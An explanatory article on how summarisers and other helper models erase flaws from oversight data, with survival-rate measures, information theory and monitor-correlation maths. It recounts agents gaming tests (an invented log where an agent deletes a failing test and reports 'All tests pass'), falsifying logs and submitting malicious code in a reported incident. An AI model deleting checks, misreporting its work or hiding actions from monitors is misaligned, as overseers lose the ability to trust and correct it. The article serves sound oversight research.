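# How helper models remove flaws from oversight data, and how to check what each step keeps

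## What oversight data is and where helper models alter it

*Oversight data* consists of the records and labels that people or models use to judge, correct or train an AI system. It includes the verdicts of paid raters, transcripts of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and logs of what a system did while it worked. Much of its value comes from recording what went wrong. For example, a developer keeps the transcript of a chatbot giving dangerous advice because the advice is dangerous. A *flaw* is the property that the data is meant to capture, such as a factual error, a threat, a deception or a shortcut.

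The *raw record* is the text, log or label before any model alters it. The *overseer* is the person or model that reads the data and judges, for example, whether an answer is worse, a program cheated or a user needs a warning. In a small project, the overseer can read the raw record. In a large one, a *helper model* usually transforms the data first by summarising a log, paraphrasing a conversation, correcting mistakes, filtering out bad items or rewriting messy ones. Each transformation is a *helper step*, and a pipeline may include several in sequence.

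Developers train language models to write clearly, politely and correctly. These habits are usually good, but a model that edits a record of rudeness or error can remove the rudeness or errors that made the record worth keeping.

### Three kinds of oversight data

A *preference label* records which of two answers to the same question is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several chatbots. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change, and advised the user to check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

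Developers collect many such labels and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels, and the reward model can then grade the answers of a chatbot in training.

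The label doesn't record the reason for the preference. In the South African example, the user may have cared about the name, the length or the advice to check. Suppose a helper model cleaning the dataset corrects "Jacob Zuma" to "Cyril Ramaphosa". Both answers are now right, but the label still favours the longer one, so the pair trains the reward model to score length and caveats higher. Labels themselves can also be flawed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

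A *red-team transcript* is a record of someone trying to make a model misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 of these transcripts with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They came from 324 paid testers, who were told to "make the AI behave badly" in open conversation. In an invented but typical example, a tester posing as a landlord asks how to get into a tenant's phone, and the assistant declines. The tester adds that the tenant may be in danger, and the assistant explains how to do it. The harmful reply is the flaw, but the tester's pressure also matters because it shows what got the assistant to stop refusing.

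At each turn, the testers in that project saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model on those picks, so each session produced both a red-team transcript and a set of preference labels.

A *monitor* is a model that reads another model's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags misbehaviour, and a *monitor input* is whatever the monitor reads. The monitored model is often an agent, which acts by running commands or using websites. The input may then include the user's request, the agent's commands, their results, and the *reasoning trace* (or chain of thought), which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A user who asks Claude to click a button on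 a website might be testing the site, or might be running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. One interaction isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the monitor needs to see a great many.

### Why helper models are there at all

A single interaction in Anthropic's system could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and include screenshots, and a model can process only a limited amount at once. Sumers and colleagues therefore had a helper model summarize each interaction in a few hundred tokens. A model then read hundreds of these summaries together and wrote a report on the user's overall pattern of activity, citing particular interactions so that a person could check them.

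The volume of data is another reason to use helper models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes using recursive summarisation, in which models summarise summaries, to inspect more than a million training transcripts. Experts working on the same assessment read hundreds of transcripts themselves. Models are also far cheaper than human readers. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that summarises conversations and groups them by theme, at a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

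Privacy is a separate reason, and it conflicts more directly with the purpose of the data. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces the prompt that Clio's summariser receives. The prompt forbids names, locations, phone numbers and every other proper noun, and it allows two sentences at most. It also includes the statement that "specificity around potentially harmful conversations is necessary for effective monitoring". A model can follow all of these instructions and still turn a threat against a named school into a threat against a school. *Urania* (2025) describes a later pipeline of the same type with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single record can affect the output. This protects users strongly, but a flaw that appears in only one conversation will tend to disappear because the guarantee is designed to hide single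 cases.

An employer whose staff must read thousands of violent transcripts has a decent reason to let a model condense or soften them first. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) gathers evidence that people who red-team AI systems suffer intrusive thoughts, poor sleep, hypervigilance and moral injury, the guilt of taking part in something one believes to be wrong. However, the testers in Ganguli and colleagues' project mostly enjoyed the work.

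Summarising also gives the data a consistent format. The summariser that Sumers and colleagues describe records the same items for every interaction, including the user's intent, any real-world outcome and the languages used. An overseer can sort and compare these entries far more easily than raw logs.

Some helper steps were never meant for oversight. An agent that works for a long time runs out of context, the stretch of text it can take into account. A common remedy is *compaction*, in which the agent writes a summary of its work so far, the system drops most of the earlier history, and the agent continues from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines how these summaries change rules about permission. In one example, an agent had received a rejection, and its summary recorded this as a standing requirement for approval that was not in the official list of permissions.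 Often no person reads such a summary. The next instance of the agent treats it as its own notes, and an overseer who starts reading the agent's working text from that point is misled by the same mistake.

### A deleted test, from raw log to label

Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether the main program does what it should. Coding agents sometimes get past a failing test by tampering with it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports explicit cheating by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, in an environment where agents could edit the test files or write the expected answers into their code.

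The following record is invented, but it is of that kind. A user has asked an agent to fix a bug in the way a shop calculates refunds. The raw log, shortened, has seven entries:

1. Test run: 41 passes, 1 failure (`test_refund_rounding`).
2. Edit to `refund.py`.
3. Test run: 41 passes, 1 failure (`test_refund_rounding`).
4. Reasoning trace: "Still failing. Removing the test will make the suite pass."
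5. Command: `rm tests/test_refund_rounding.py`
6. Test run: 41 passes, 0 failures.
7. Message to the user: "Fixed the refund bug. All tests pass."

The agent removed the check instead of repairing the code, then misreported what it had done. Entries 4 and 5 show this. Even without them, a careful reader could notice that the number of tests fell from 42 to 41.

A first helper model drops the reasoning trace from the log, cuts the repetitive test output and rewrites the commands in plain English: "The agent ran the tests and found one failure. It edited the refund code, but the failure remained. It removed a test file and ran the tests again. All tests passed. It reported the bug as fixed." This version still mentions the deletion but omits the file's name, the agent's stated motive and the drop in the number of tests. An alert overseer would ask which file the agent had removed, and why.

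A second helper model then shortens the tidied text for a dashboard: "The user asked for a fix to a refund bug. The agent edited the refund code and resolved the test failure. All tests now pass."

The second of those sentences leaves out the deletion. "Resolved the test failure" could describe either a repair or a deletion, and nearly all readers will assume a repair because the same sentence mentions an edit to the code. Yet it is hard to find a false statement in the summary, since the failure did go away and the remaining tests do pass. A checker looking only for invented facts could approve it.

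In the last step, the overseer, who has seen only the summary, labels the run "task completed, no misconduct". If the developer trains on that label, the training rewards the agent for deleting the test. Archiving the raw log does not undo this unless someone goes back and reads it.

The dashboard text is an *abstractive summary*, which restates the source in new words. An *extractive summary* copies passages from the source. If the second helper model had copied passages from the raw log, it might still have left out entry 5, but it could not have reworded that entry as a success.

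A developer can measure how often this happens in a given pipeline by using *planted flaws*, which are known flaws put into test data to see whether they remain detectable after a helper step. Suppose the developer plants a deleted test in each of 100 logs. Overseers detect 90 of the deletions in the raw logs, and 36 of those 90 remain detectable in the summaries. The *survival rate* is the share of flaws detectable in the raw record that remain detectable after the helper step, here 36 out of 90, or 40%. The ten deletions that nobody could detect in the raw logs do not count against the helper model. The developer also needs the *false alarm rate*, the share of flawless items that an overseer flags, because without it an overseer who flags every log would appear to show that nothing had been lost.

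### Lost, missed or hidden

When someone discovers months later that an agent deleted a test, they know at first only that oversight failed, not why. The helper model may have accidentally removed the flaw from the data, the overseer may have overlooked evidence that was there, or the agent may have hidden what it did so that the evidence was never recorded. Each cause needs a different fix, and it is easy to blame the wrong one.

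METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case of accidental loss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied on other AI agents to do much of the reading. One of the intruding agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode reported the event but did not clearly say that it was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged the write-up substantially misleading. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first may have overstated the problem. METR saw no outright lie from either analysis agent, and no specific evidence that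 either had played the matter down on purpose.

Overseers miss errors even when no helper model has altered the data. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology firm supervised a web-browsing agent and could inspect its actions and screenshots. On a question about the price of aquarium passes, ten of twelve finished attempts ended in a wrong answer. On a recipe search, the agent in most of the failed attempts never scrolled down to the relevant section, although its heading was visible on the screen. In a later study with twelve participants, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These samples are small, and the original display mixed summaries with the individual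 steps, so the summaries may have caused some of the misses.

Model overseers have the same weakness. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cheating attempts on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger, multi-file ones. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. Still, if an overseer misses a flaw when reading a summary, that counts against the summary only if the overseer would have caught the flaw in the raw log.

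Concealment is different because it corrupts the raw record. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked out how to make their logs show one command while another ran, and METR found such falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of them were small experiments and easy to spot. If they had been subtle, even a perfect helper model would have passed the false entries along unchanged.

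A fabricated summary can look the same as a careless one, so it is hard to tell accident from concealment when the helper model has something to hide or is itself the system under oversight. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* cites a red-teaming study by Remedios and colleagues in which a misaligned coding agent could fabricate facts in its compaction summaries, since nobody was monitoring them. METR could not rule out that its own analysis agents had sometimes misled it deliberately.

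The refund example has a little of both. The agent's closing message was untrue, and the raw log contradicted it two entries earlier, but the helper models kept the agent's version and dropped the contradiction. This kind of loss is also the failure that a pipeline's builder is best placed to fix, because the builder chose the helper step and can usually compare its input with its output.

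## The ways a rewrite removes a flaw

A builder who compares a helper step's output with its input may find six kinds of damage. The model may have corrected an error, softened the tone, omitted a detail, turned a hedge into a firm statement, added an interpretation, or declined to repeat harmful content.

### Six changes, line by line

The most obvious way a rewrite removes a flaw is by correcting it. In *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues (2024) recorded Swiss schoolchildren speaking English and ran the recordings through several speech recognisers. One pupil said "It have a Lampe", which OpenAI's Whisper transcribed as "it has a lamp". The transcript omits the wrong verb form and the German word, both of which a language teacher would want to know about.

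A rewrite that softens a sentence's tone can remove a threat without deleting the sentence. Suppose a user writes to a company's chatbot, "Tell your manager I know what time she leaves work." A summary might read, "The user was frustrated and asked the assistant to contact a manager." Each part of the summary is arguably true, but it omits the threat, which was the remark about when the manager leaves work.

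A rewrite can remove part of a text by leaving it out, without rewording anything. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) used models to restate opinions that French citizens had sent to a national consultation. One contributor wanted all of Europe's universities to work on an open-source browser, search engine and email service to compete with the internet giants. The model's version kept the browser, search engine and email service but left out the universities.

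Hedges are short, so they are easy to cut. An agent might note, "I think the backup finished, but I didn't check." If the summary reads "The backup finished", the overseer can't see that the agent skipped the check. If the backup turns out to be missing, the agent will also look as if it lied, even though it said it was unsure. The compaction summary that turned one rejection into a standing rule contained a similar error.

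Models also add claims that the source doesn't make. One French contributor wrote, "Tax owners of large-engine vehicles." The model wrote that the state should tax them to encourage people to choose less polluting vehicles. The contributor gave no reason. The model's is sensible, but the contributor may have been thinking of fairness or revenue. Similarly, a model rewriting an agent's log might write "deleted the file to free up space" when the log records only the deletion. The added motive may well be charitable to the agent, since a model reviewing a transcript can adopt the viewpoint of the agent it reviews.

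Finally, a helper model may decline to repeat what it read. Suppose an assistant has told a user, "He won't wake up if you crush four of them into his tea." The helper might write, "The assistant gave advice about medication that I can't repeat here." An overseer who reads this at least knows to open the raw record. "The assistant discussed medication" is a worse summary because it makes the exchange look harmless and gives no sign that anything was left out.

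### Why models do this unasked

A language model learns by predicting the next token in large amounts of text, most of it more or less correct. Any particular mistake is therefore improbable, so when the model reaches one in a source, it gives some probability to the corrected word as well as to the original. Many systems always pick the most probable token. If the correction has a 55% chance and the copy 45%, such a system makes the correction on every run, rather than on 55% of them.

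Speech recognition makes the competition easy to see. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two candidate words, given a sound, are:

P(has | sound) / P(have | sound) = [P(sound | has) / P(sound | have)] × [P(has) / P(have)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sound fits "have" three times as well as "has", but "has" is twenty times as common after "it". Multiplying the two ratios favours "has" by nearly 7 to 1, so the recogniser writes a word the child didn't say. Modern recognisers don't usually multiply two separate numbers like this, but many choose each word partly based on the words they have already written, which has much the same effect.

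Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (*What Counts as an Error?*, 2026) tested this with eleven recognisers on recordings of people who stutter. They scored each transcript against both what the speaker actually said and what the speaker meant to say. NVIDIA's Canary model, which uses its own earlier words as context, had the lowest word error rate on the intended wording (13.9%), but a rate of 22.0% on the actual wording. Another NVIDIA model, which relies more directly on the sound, had the lowest rate on the actual wording (17.2%) but ranked fifth on the intended wording (27.4%). The same broad pattern held among NVIDIA models trained on the same data, so differences in training data are unlikely to explain all of it.

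A helper model working on text can copy words directly from the source, which makes it much easier to keep them unchanged, but it still measurably favours probable wording. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Lequeu and colleagues used four models to compute the perplexity of the citizens' original passages and of the rewrites. Rewriting roughly halved it on all four, for example from 10.0 to 4.6 on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that drop comes from corrected spelling. But a flaw often consists of improbable words, which are the words a rewrite is most likely to replace.

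Later training probably explains the politeness and the added reasons. If raters favour courteous and complete answers, a model trained on their preferences will tend to soften a blunt demand and add a justification. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. A request to summarise a poisoning recipe contains many of the same words as a request to write one, so the model can refuse the summary too, even though the task requires repeating the content.

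### A request to change only the spaces

Even a narrow instruction may not prevent all this. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) used datasets that pair a learner's English sentence with a human annotator's corrected version, known as the reference text. The reference texts had stray spaces around punctuation, left over from the format that scoring tools require. A standard program fixed most of the spacing but not all, so the researchers used Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. Their prompt ended, "Only change spaces, you must not change punctuation."

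In three datasets, the model changed more than spaces in 6.2%, 6.5% and 8.4% of the examples. For instance, it deleted the repeated "and" in "to a cafe and and I drank a drink". The researchers labelled 284 of the altered examples from each dataset by hand. Between 72% and 81% of the changes were necessary corrections of mistakes the human annotators had left in. Another 3–12% were optional, and 10–13% were wrong, meaning that the model failed to fix a mistake or introduced a new one. The annotator could not assess the rest.

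These edits do more good than harm for anyone who wants clean reference texts, and they revealed that at least 5–6% of the references contained annotators' mistakes. But they would badly mislead someone using the dataset to find out how careful the annotators had been, because the helper step repairs most of the oversights it touches before anyone counts them. The wrong edits also add new mistakes to about 1% of the dataset or less, and a reader would naturally blame those on the annotators too.

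The edits also affected the models trained on the data. Staruch and colleagues trained three smaller models to correct grammar, with and without the altered examples. Including these examples raised recall, the share of learners' errors that a model corrects, by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. Including the same examples in their original form lowered it by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The differences are small but consistent, and they show that unrequested corrections in the training data made the models correct more freely.

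Spacing corrections are unusually easy to check, because a builder can strip every space from both versions and compare what remains. Judging other corrections depends on what counts as an error. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) asked models to repair scanning errors in old English and Finnish texts, and the models also modernised the spelling. OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the rate of wrong characters in the English texts by 58% when differences between old and modern spelling were ignored, but by only 35% when they were counted. For Finnish, counting them turned a 12% improvement into a 10% deterioration. A historian of politics could therefore find the step useful while a historian of spelling found it harmful.

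### Reasons that nobody gave

The instruction was looser in the French consultation. The models had to turn each passage into a clear opinion that a reader could understand on its own. They could use context from elsewhere in the same contribution, but were not allowed to add anything the text didn't express.

Annotators edited 26.7% of the clarifications. Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 of the edited ones, 25 from each of four models, and sorted the errors. Added analysis or conclusions made up 72% of the errors, awkward phrasing or needless introductions 13%, misunderstandings or important omissions 12%, and details that did not belong 3%. If the sample is representative, added analysis appeared in about one in five of all clarifications, even though the prompt had ruled it out. All four models added analysis. It accounted for 80% of the errors from Llama's 70-billion-parameter version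 and 60% of those from the 8-billion one.

One reason may be that the models wrote to a standard length, trimming long passages and padding short ones. Their clarifications were about 178 characters long whether or not they needed correcting. The original passages averaged 143 characters when the clarification was corrected and 203 when it passed unedited. Annotators often removed the padding, and 40% of the corrected versions were the model's text with something deleted.

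The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2 9B, on the annotators' versions and checked 100 of its outputs. Only 2% contained added analysis, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, but 12% now misstated the opinion, mostly by oversimplifying it. A builder who tested the model only for added analysis would miss its most common fault.

### Summaries that shift the tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured changes of tone directly. They took 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews and had four models summarise them. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Their score is the share of pairs in which the two labels differ:

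framing-change rate = (summaries whose label differs from their source's label) / (all summaries)

For the reviews, three of the models scored between 14.5% and 16%, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 34.5%. For the interviews, all four scored between 21.9% and 26.2%.

Softening accounts for much of this, but not all. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In interviews, 9–13% of summaries went from negative to neutral, but 7–9% went from neutral to negative. Complete reversals were rare in both. An overseer looking for hostility should worry most about the change from negative to neutral, because a neutral summary gives them no reason to open the source.

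I would not assume these rates hold for a current pipeline. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and three of the four are small. The labels also come from a single classifier, so some of the apparent shifts may be due to its inconsistency. The classifier has only three labels, which is very coarse. A summary that turned a death threat into a complaint about delivery would count as unchanged, because both are negative.

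The same study found that the summaries had a mild bias toward the start of the source over the middle. In 4–8% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer in meaning to the first third than to the middle third. This matters for agent logs, where the first third is often routine setup.

### Speech recognition that corrects the speaker

Speech recognition is a useful test case because researchers have the audio as an independent record, and because teachers in language and reading lessons are assessing the mistakes.

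An average accuracy score can also be badly misleading. *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (Smith, Yee and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of children aged five to nine reading set sentences aloud. One baseline was a fake transcript that repeated the set sentence, whatever the child had said. Its word error rate was 6.5%, compared with 9.7% for the largest version of Whisper tested, used without tuning. Yet the fake transcript detected no reading mistakes, because it always matched the set sentence.

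Michot and colleagues avoided this problem by separately scoring the words that human annotators had marked as learners' errors. Whisper Large had the lowest overall word error rate, 25%, but its survival rate for the marked errors was 53%. A smaller model trained on the pupils' own speech had a higher overall word error rate, 30%, but a survival rate of 62%. Some of the lost errors were simply misheard, but many were corrected. When a pupil wrongly said "have", Whisper wrote "has" 23% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the smaller model.

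Later work supports these 2024 results. *Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition in L2 Learners' Spontaneous Speech* (Koizumi, 2025) compared three recognisers on Japanese learners of English. All three tended to correct wrong verb and noun forms. Whisper did so the most and was also the most accurate overall.

Such a transcript is still adequate for some uses. Koizumi (2026), in *Beyond ASR Transcription Accuracy*, found that a measure of how varied a learner's grammar was gave similar results on Whisper's transcripts and human ones, with a correlation of 0.79. Whisper's transcripts were less reliable for claims about particular constructions. Recognisers also don't always tidy up speech. *Mind the Pause* (2026) reports that two strong recognisers often kept the hesitations and repetitions in Indian-language conversation.

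The most encouraging result comes from a study of Dutch children reading aloud. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) accepted a recogniser's transcript without a human check only if it matched the set text exactly. A misreading could still be accepted if the recogniser corrected it to the set text, and this occasionally happened, but at least 98.3% of the accepted readings were correct. In the cleaner of the two collections, about half of all readings contained a mistake and the method accepted 42% of readings, so only one or two in every hundred mistaken readings were accepted as correct. People still have to check all the readings the method doesn't accept.

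A pipeline can do similar damage afterwards with fixed rules and no language model. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026), in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, trained classifiers to recognise what a speaker was doing with each utterance, such as asking, answering or playing for time. Heavy transcript cleaning lowered the scores in all 15 combinations of neural model and dataset. Removing only fillers such as "um" and "mhm" had mixed effects on telephone calls but did real harm on meetings, where the share of moments a simple classifier recognised as stalling before an answer fell from 31% to 10%. An overseer who wants to know whether someone hesitated therefore needs a transcript that keeps fillers like "um".

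### Flaws and the signs that reveal them

Before adding a step, a builder can list the words or details that would reveal each flaw, then look for them in the step's output. The last column below is a judgement based on the mechanisms above, not a measured ranking.

| Flaw | Words or details that reveal it | Step most likely to erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error in an answer | The wrong name, date or figure itself | Correcting or "cleaning" a dataset |
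| Language or reading mistake | Wrong word forms, skipped or repeated words | Speech recognition, grammar correction |
| Threat | A named target, a time or place, knowledge of someone's routine | Removing personal details, polite paraphrase |
| Hostility | Insults, swearing, capitals, repeated messages | Paraphrase, short summary |
| Deception | A false statement and the log entry that contradicts it | A summary built from the agent's closing message |
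| Shortcut, such as a deleted test | The exact command, the file name, a changed number of tests | Rewriting a log in plain English |
| Unchecked claim | "I think", "probably", "didn't check" | Short summary, compaction |
| Missing justification | A bare demand or action with no reason attached | Clarifying or expanding a text |
| Pressure that ended a refusal | The order of turns, repeated requests, a changing story | Summarising a conversation as a single request |
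| Harmful instructions | Specific steps, materials and quantities | Any rewrite by a model trained to refuse |
| Careless or unsure annotator | Mistakes left in, hesitation, a reason that doesn't fit the label | Correcting references, rewriting explanations |
| Hesitation in speech | "Um", restarts, a delay before an answer | Transcript clean-up |

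## Deciding whether to add a helper step, and what to keep beside it

Overseers have limited time, so a summary may help them more than a raw record they never finish reading, even though it can only repeat or lose what the record contains. With unlimited time, they would have no use for the summary. Whether it helps them more depends mostly on which flaw they are looking for.

### What an ideal reader loses

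Let F stand for whether a transcript contains a given flaw, X for the raw record and Z for the processed text. *Mutual information*, written I(F;X), is the average number of bits by which reading X reduces uncertainty about F. The *data processing inequality* relates the two texts:

I(F;Z) ≤ I(F;X)

If the helper model works from the raw record alone, the processed text can't contain more information about the flaw than the record did. A helper that also reruns a program's tests adds new evidence, so its output may be more informative than the original log.

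If one transcript in a hundred is flawed, the total uncertainty about F is only about 0.08 bits. At a perplexity of 10, each token of the transcript carries about 3.3 bits, so a thousand tokens carry over 3,000. A summary can therefore preserve nearly all the information in a transcript and still contain no information about the flaw. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimates I(X;Z), the information a summary retains about its source, as a general measure of a summariser's quality. A high score on that measure does not guarantee that any particular flaw survives in the summary.

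The statistician David Blackwell studied the same problem in terms of decisions. A *garbling* of X is a copy made by passing X through some process, possibly random, that has no other access to the truth. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives the modern form of Blackwell's theorem: if Z is a garbling of X, a reader who reasons correctly does at least as well with X as with Z, whatever the decision. One direction of the argument is short, because anyone who has the raw record can run the helper model on it and then do whatever a reader of the summary would have done.

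Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, also proved the converse for cases with two possible states, such as flawed and flawless. If X is at least as good as Z for every decision, then some garbling of X is equivalent to Z. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, described this case using two kinds of error, here false alarms and misses. One helper step is better than another for every overseer only if it allows no more misses than the other at every false alarm rate. Many pairs of steps can't be ranked this way. For example, one summariser may quote every threat but leave out every file deletion, while another does the reverse.

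### Why a real overseer can gain

These theorems assume a reader with unlimited time and skill. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They give the example of encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted text contains as much information as the plain text, because a reader with infinite computing power could decrypt it. Anyone else can learn almost nothing from it until it is decrypted.

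Their definition specifies the set V of prediction rules that a reader can actually use. The *usable information* about F in X is:

I_V(X → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | X)

Here H_V(F | X) is the lowest average surprise any rule in V can achieve given X, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the rule assigned to the true value of F. H_V(F) is the same quantity without any input. If V contains every possible rule, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality applies. If V contains only the judgements a tired reviewer can make in five minutes, Z can score higher than X. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles the two ideas by noting that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) continues this work with a measure of what a computationally limited observer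 can learn from data.

Models can gain from summaries too. In a study by He and colleagues, small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters condensed synthetic patient records for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the patients was 4 percentage points higher with the summaries than with the full records. Summaries don't always help, though. On financial filings, GPT-4o reached only 97% of the accuracy it had with the full text. The summarisers also knew each question in advance, whereas an overseer looking for unfamiliar misbehaviour can't tell the helper model what to preserve. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, probably cope better with long texts and gain less from a summary, but summaries would still save human reviewers reading time.

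The same experiments suggest that money is better spent on a larger helper model than on a larger overseer, because even a capable overseer can't recover information that a weak helper has dropped. On the patient records, moving from a summariser of about 1 billion parameters to one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the model that read the summaries from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by no more than 12%.

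### Ten thousand transcripts

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a certain flaw. A careful enough reader could detect the flaw in all 100 from the raw transcripts. The reviewers have time to read either 500 raw transcripts or summaries of all 10,000.

A random sample of 500 raw transcripts will include about five flawed ones. Because the transcripts are long, reviewers detect only 60% of the flaws, or about three. If 80% of the flaws survive in the summaries, and reviewers detect 90% of those because the text is short, they will find 100 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 of every 100 flawed transcripts.

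Now suppose the flaw is a deleted test, which this summariser nearly always describes as a repair. Its survival rate is 2%, and the reviewers find 100 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8. The two reading plans break even at the survival rate s where

s = (500 / 10,000) × (0.60 / 0.90) ≈ 3.3%

| Reading plan | Flaws found, out of 100 | Apparent share of flawed transcripts (true share 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 raw transcripts | 3 | 0.6% |
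| 10,000 summaries, 80% survival | 72 | 0.72% |
| 10,000 summaries, 2% survival | 1.8 | 0.018% |

The right choice therefore depends on the type of flaw. The break-even survival rate is low, so summaries are clearly better for any flaw that survives reasonably often.

The last column is a reason to read some raw transcripts anyway. Reviewers who find three flaws in 500 transcripts will realise the problem is common, but if they find two in 10,000 summaries, they will probably think it is rare and may not look further. Reading even a small random sample of raw transcripts guards against that mistake.

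Reading raw logs catches the most deleted tests, but it still misses 97 out of 100. A better option is to change the step so that a short program, using almost no compute, searches every raw log for commands that delete test files and sends reviewers the matches in full.

The figure of 72 also leaves out the time spent on false alarms. Suppose the reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the flawless summaries, and checking any flag means reading the raw transcript, which takes as long as reading 20 summaries. Allowing time for those checks, they get through about 7,450 summaries and find 54 flaws. With a false alarm rate of 5% they find 34, which is still more than ten times what they would find by reading only raw transcripts.

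The survival rates here are made up, but real summaries also lose some kinds of detail much more often than others. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model condense 300 sections of company filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether each company's outlook was good, neutral or bad. Their verdict on the summary differed from their verdict on the source in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7% when they read the source again. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back, 37% of the changed verdicts returned to the original. Adding the same number of other omitted facts restored 16–19%.

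### When losses add up

If three helper steps each preserve 90% of flaws independently, together they preserve 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Steps run by similar models may not be independent, in which case the total can range from 70%, if each step loses different flaws, to 90%, if all three lose the same ones.

The result can be worse than 70, because each step after the first works from text that an earlier step has already changed. In the refund example, the first helper model's vague "removed a test file" was much easier for the second to drop than the exact command would have been.

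Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up over long chains of edits. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields, asked for an edit, and then asked for its reversal, which should have restored the original document. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, scored 96.8% after one pair of edits and 80.9% after ten. If each pair had preserved 96.8% of what remained, the final score would have been about 72%, so the later pairs did less damage than the first one suggested.

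Among the other models, GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one pair, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. A builder therefore needs to test the whole chain, because multiplying the result from one step won't reliably predict the final loss. These scores cover a document's general content, and a particular flaw could survive much more or less often. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains of repeated translation also usually distorted the text more.

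Shared blind spots do more harm when a builder adds a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Let the two models miss flaws at rates p₁ and p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both fail:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model misses 10% of flaws independently, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.4, both miss 4.6%.

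Choosing models from different developers gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open-weight models judging true and false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculated that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

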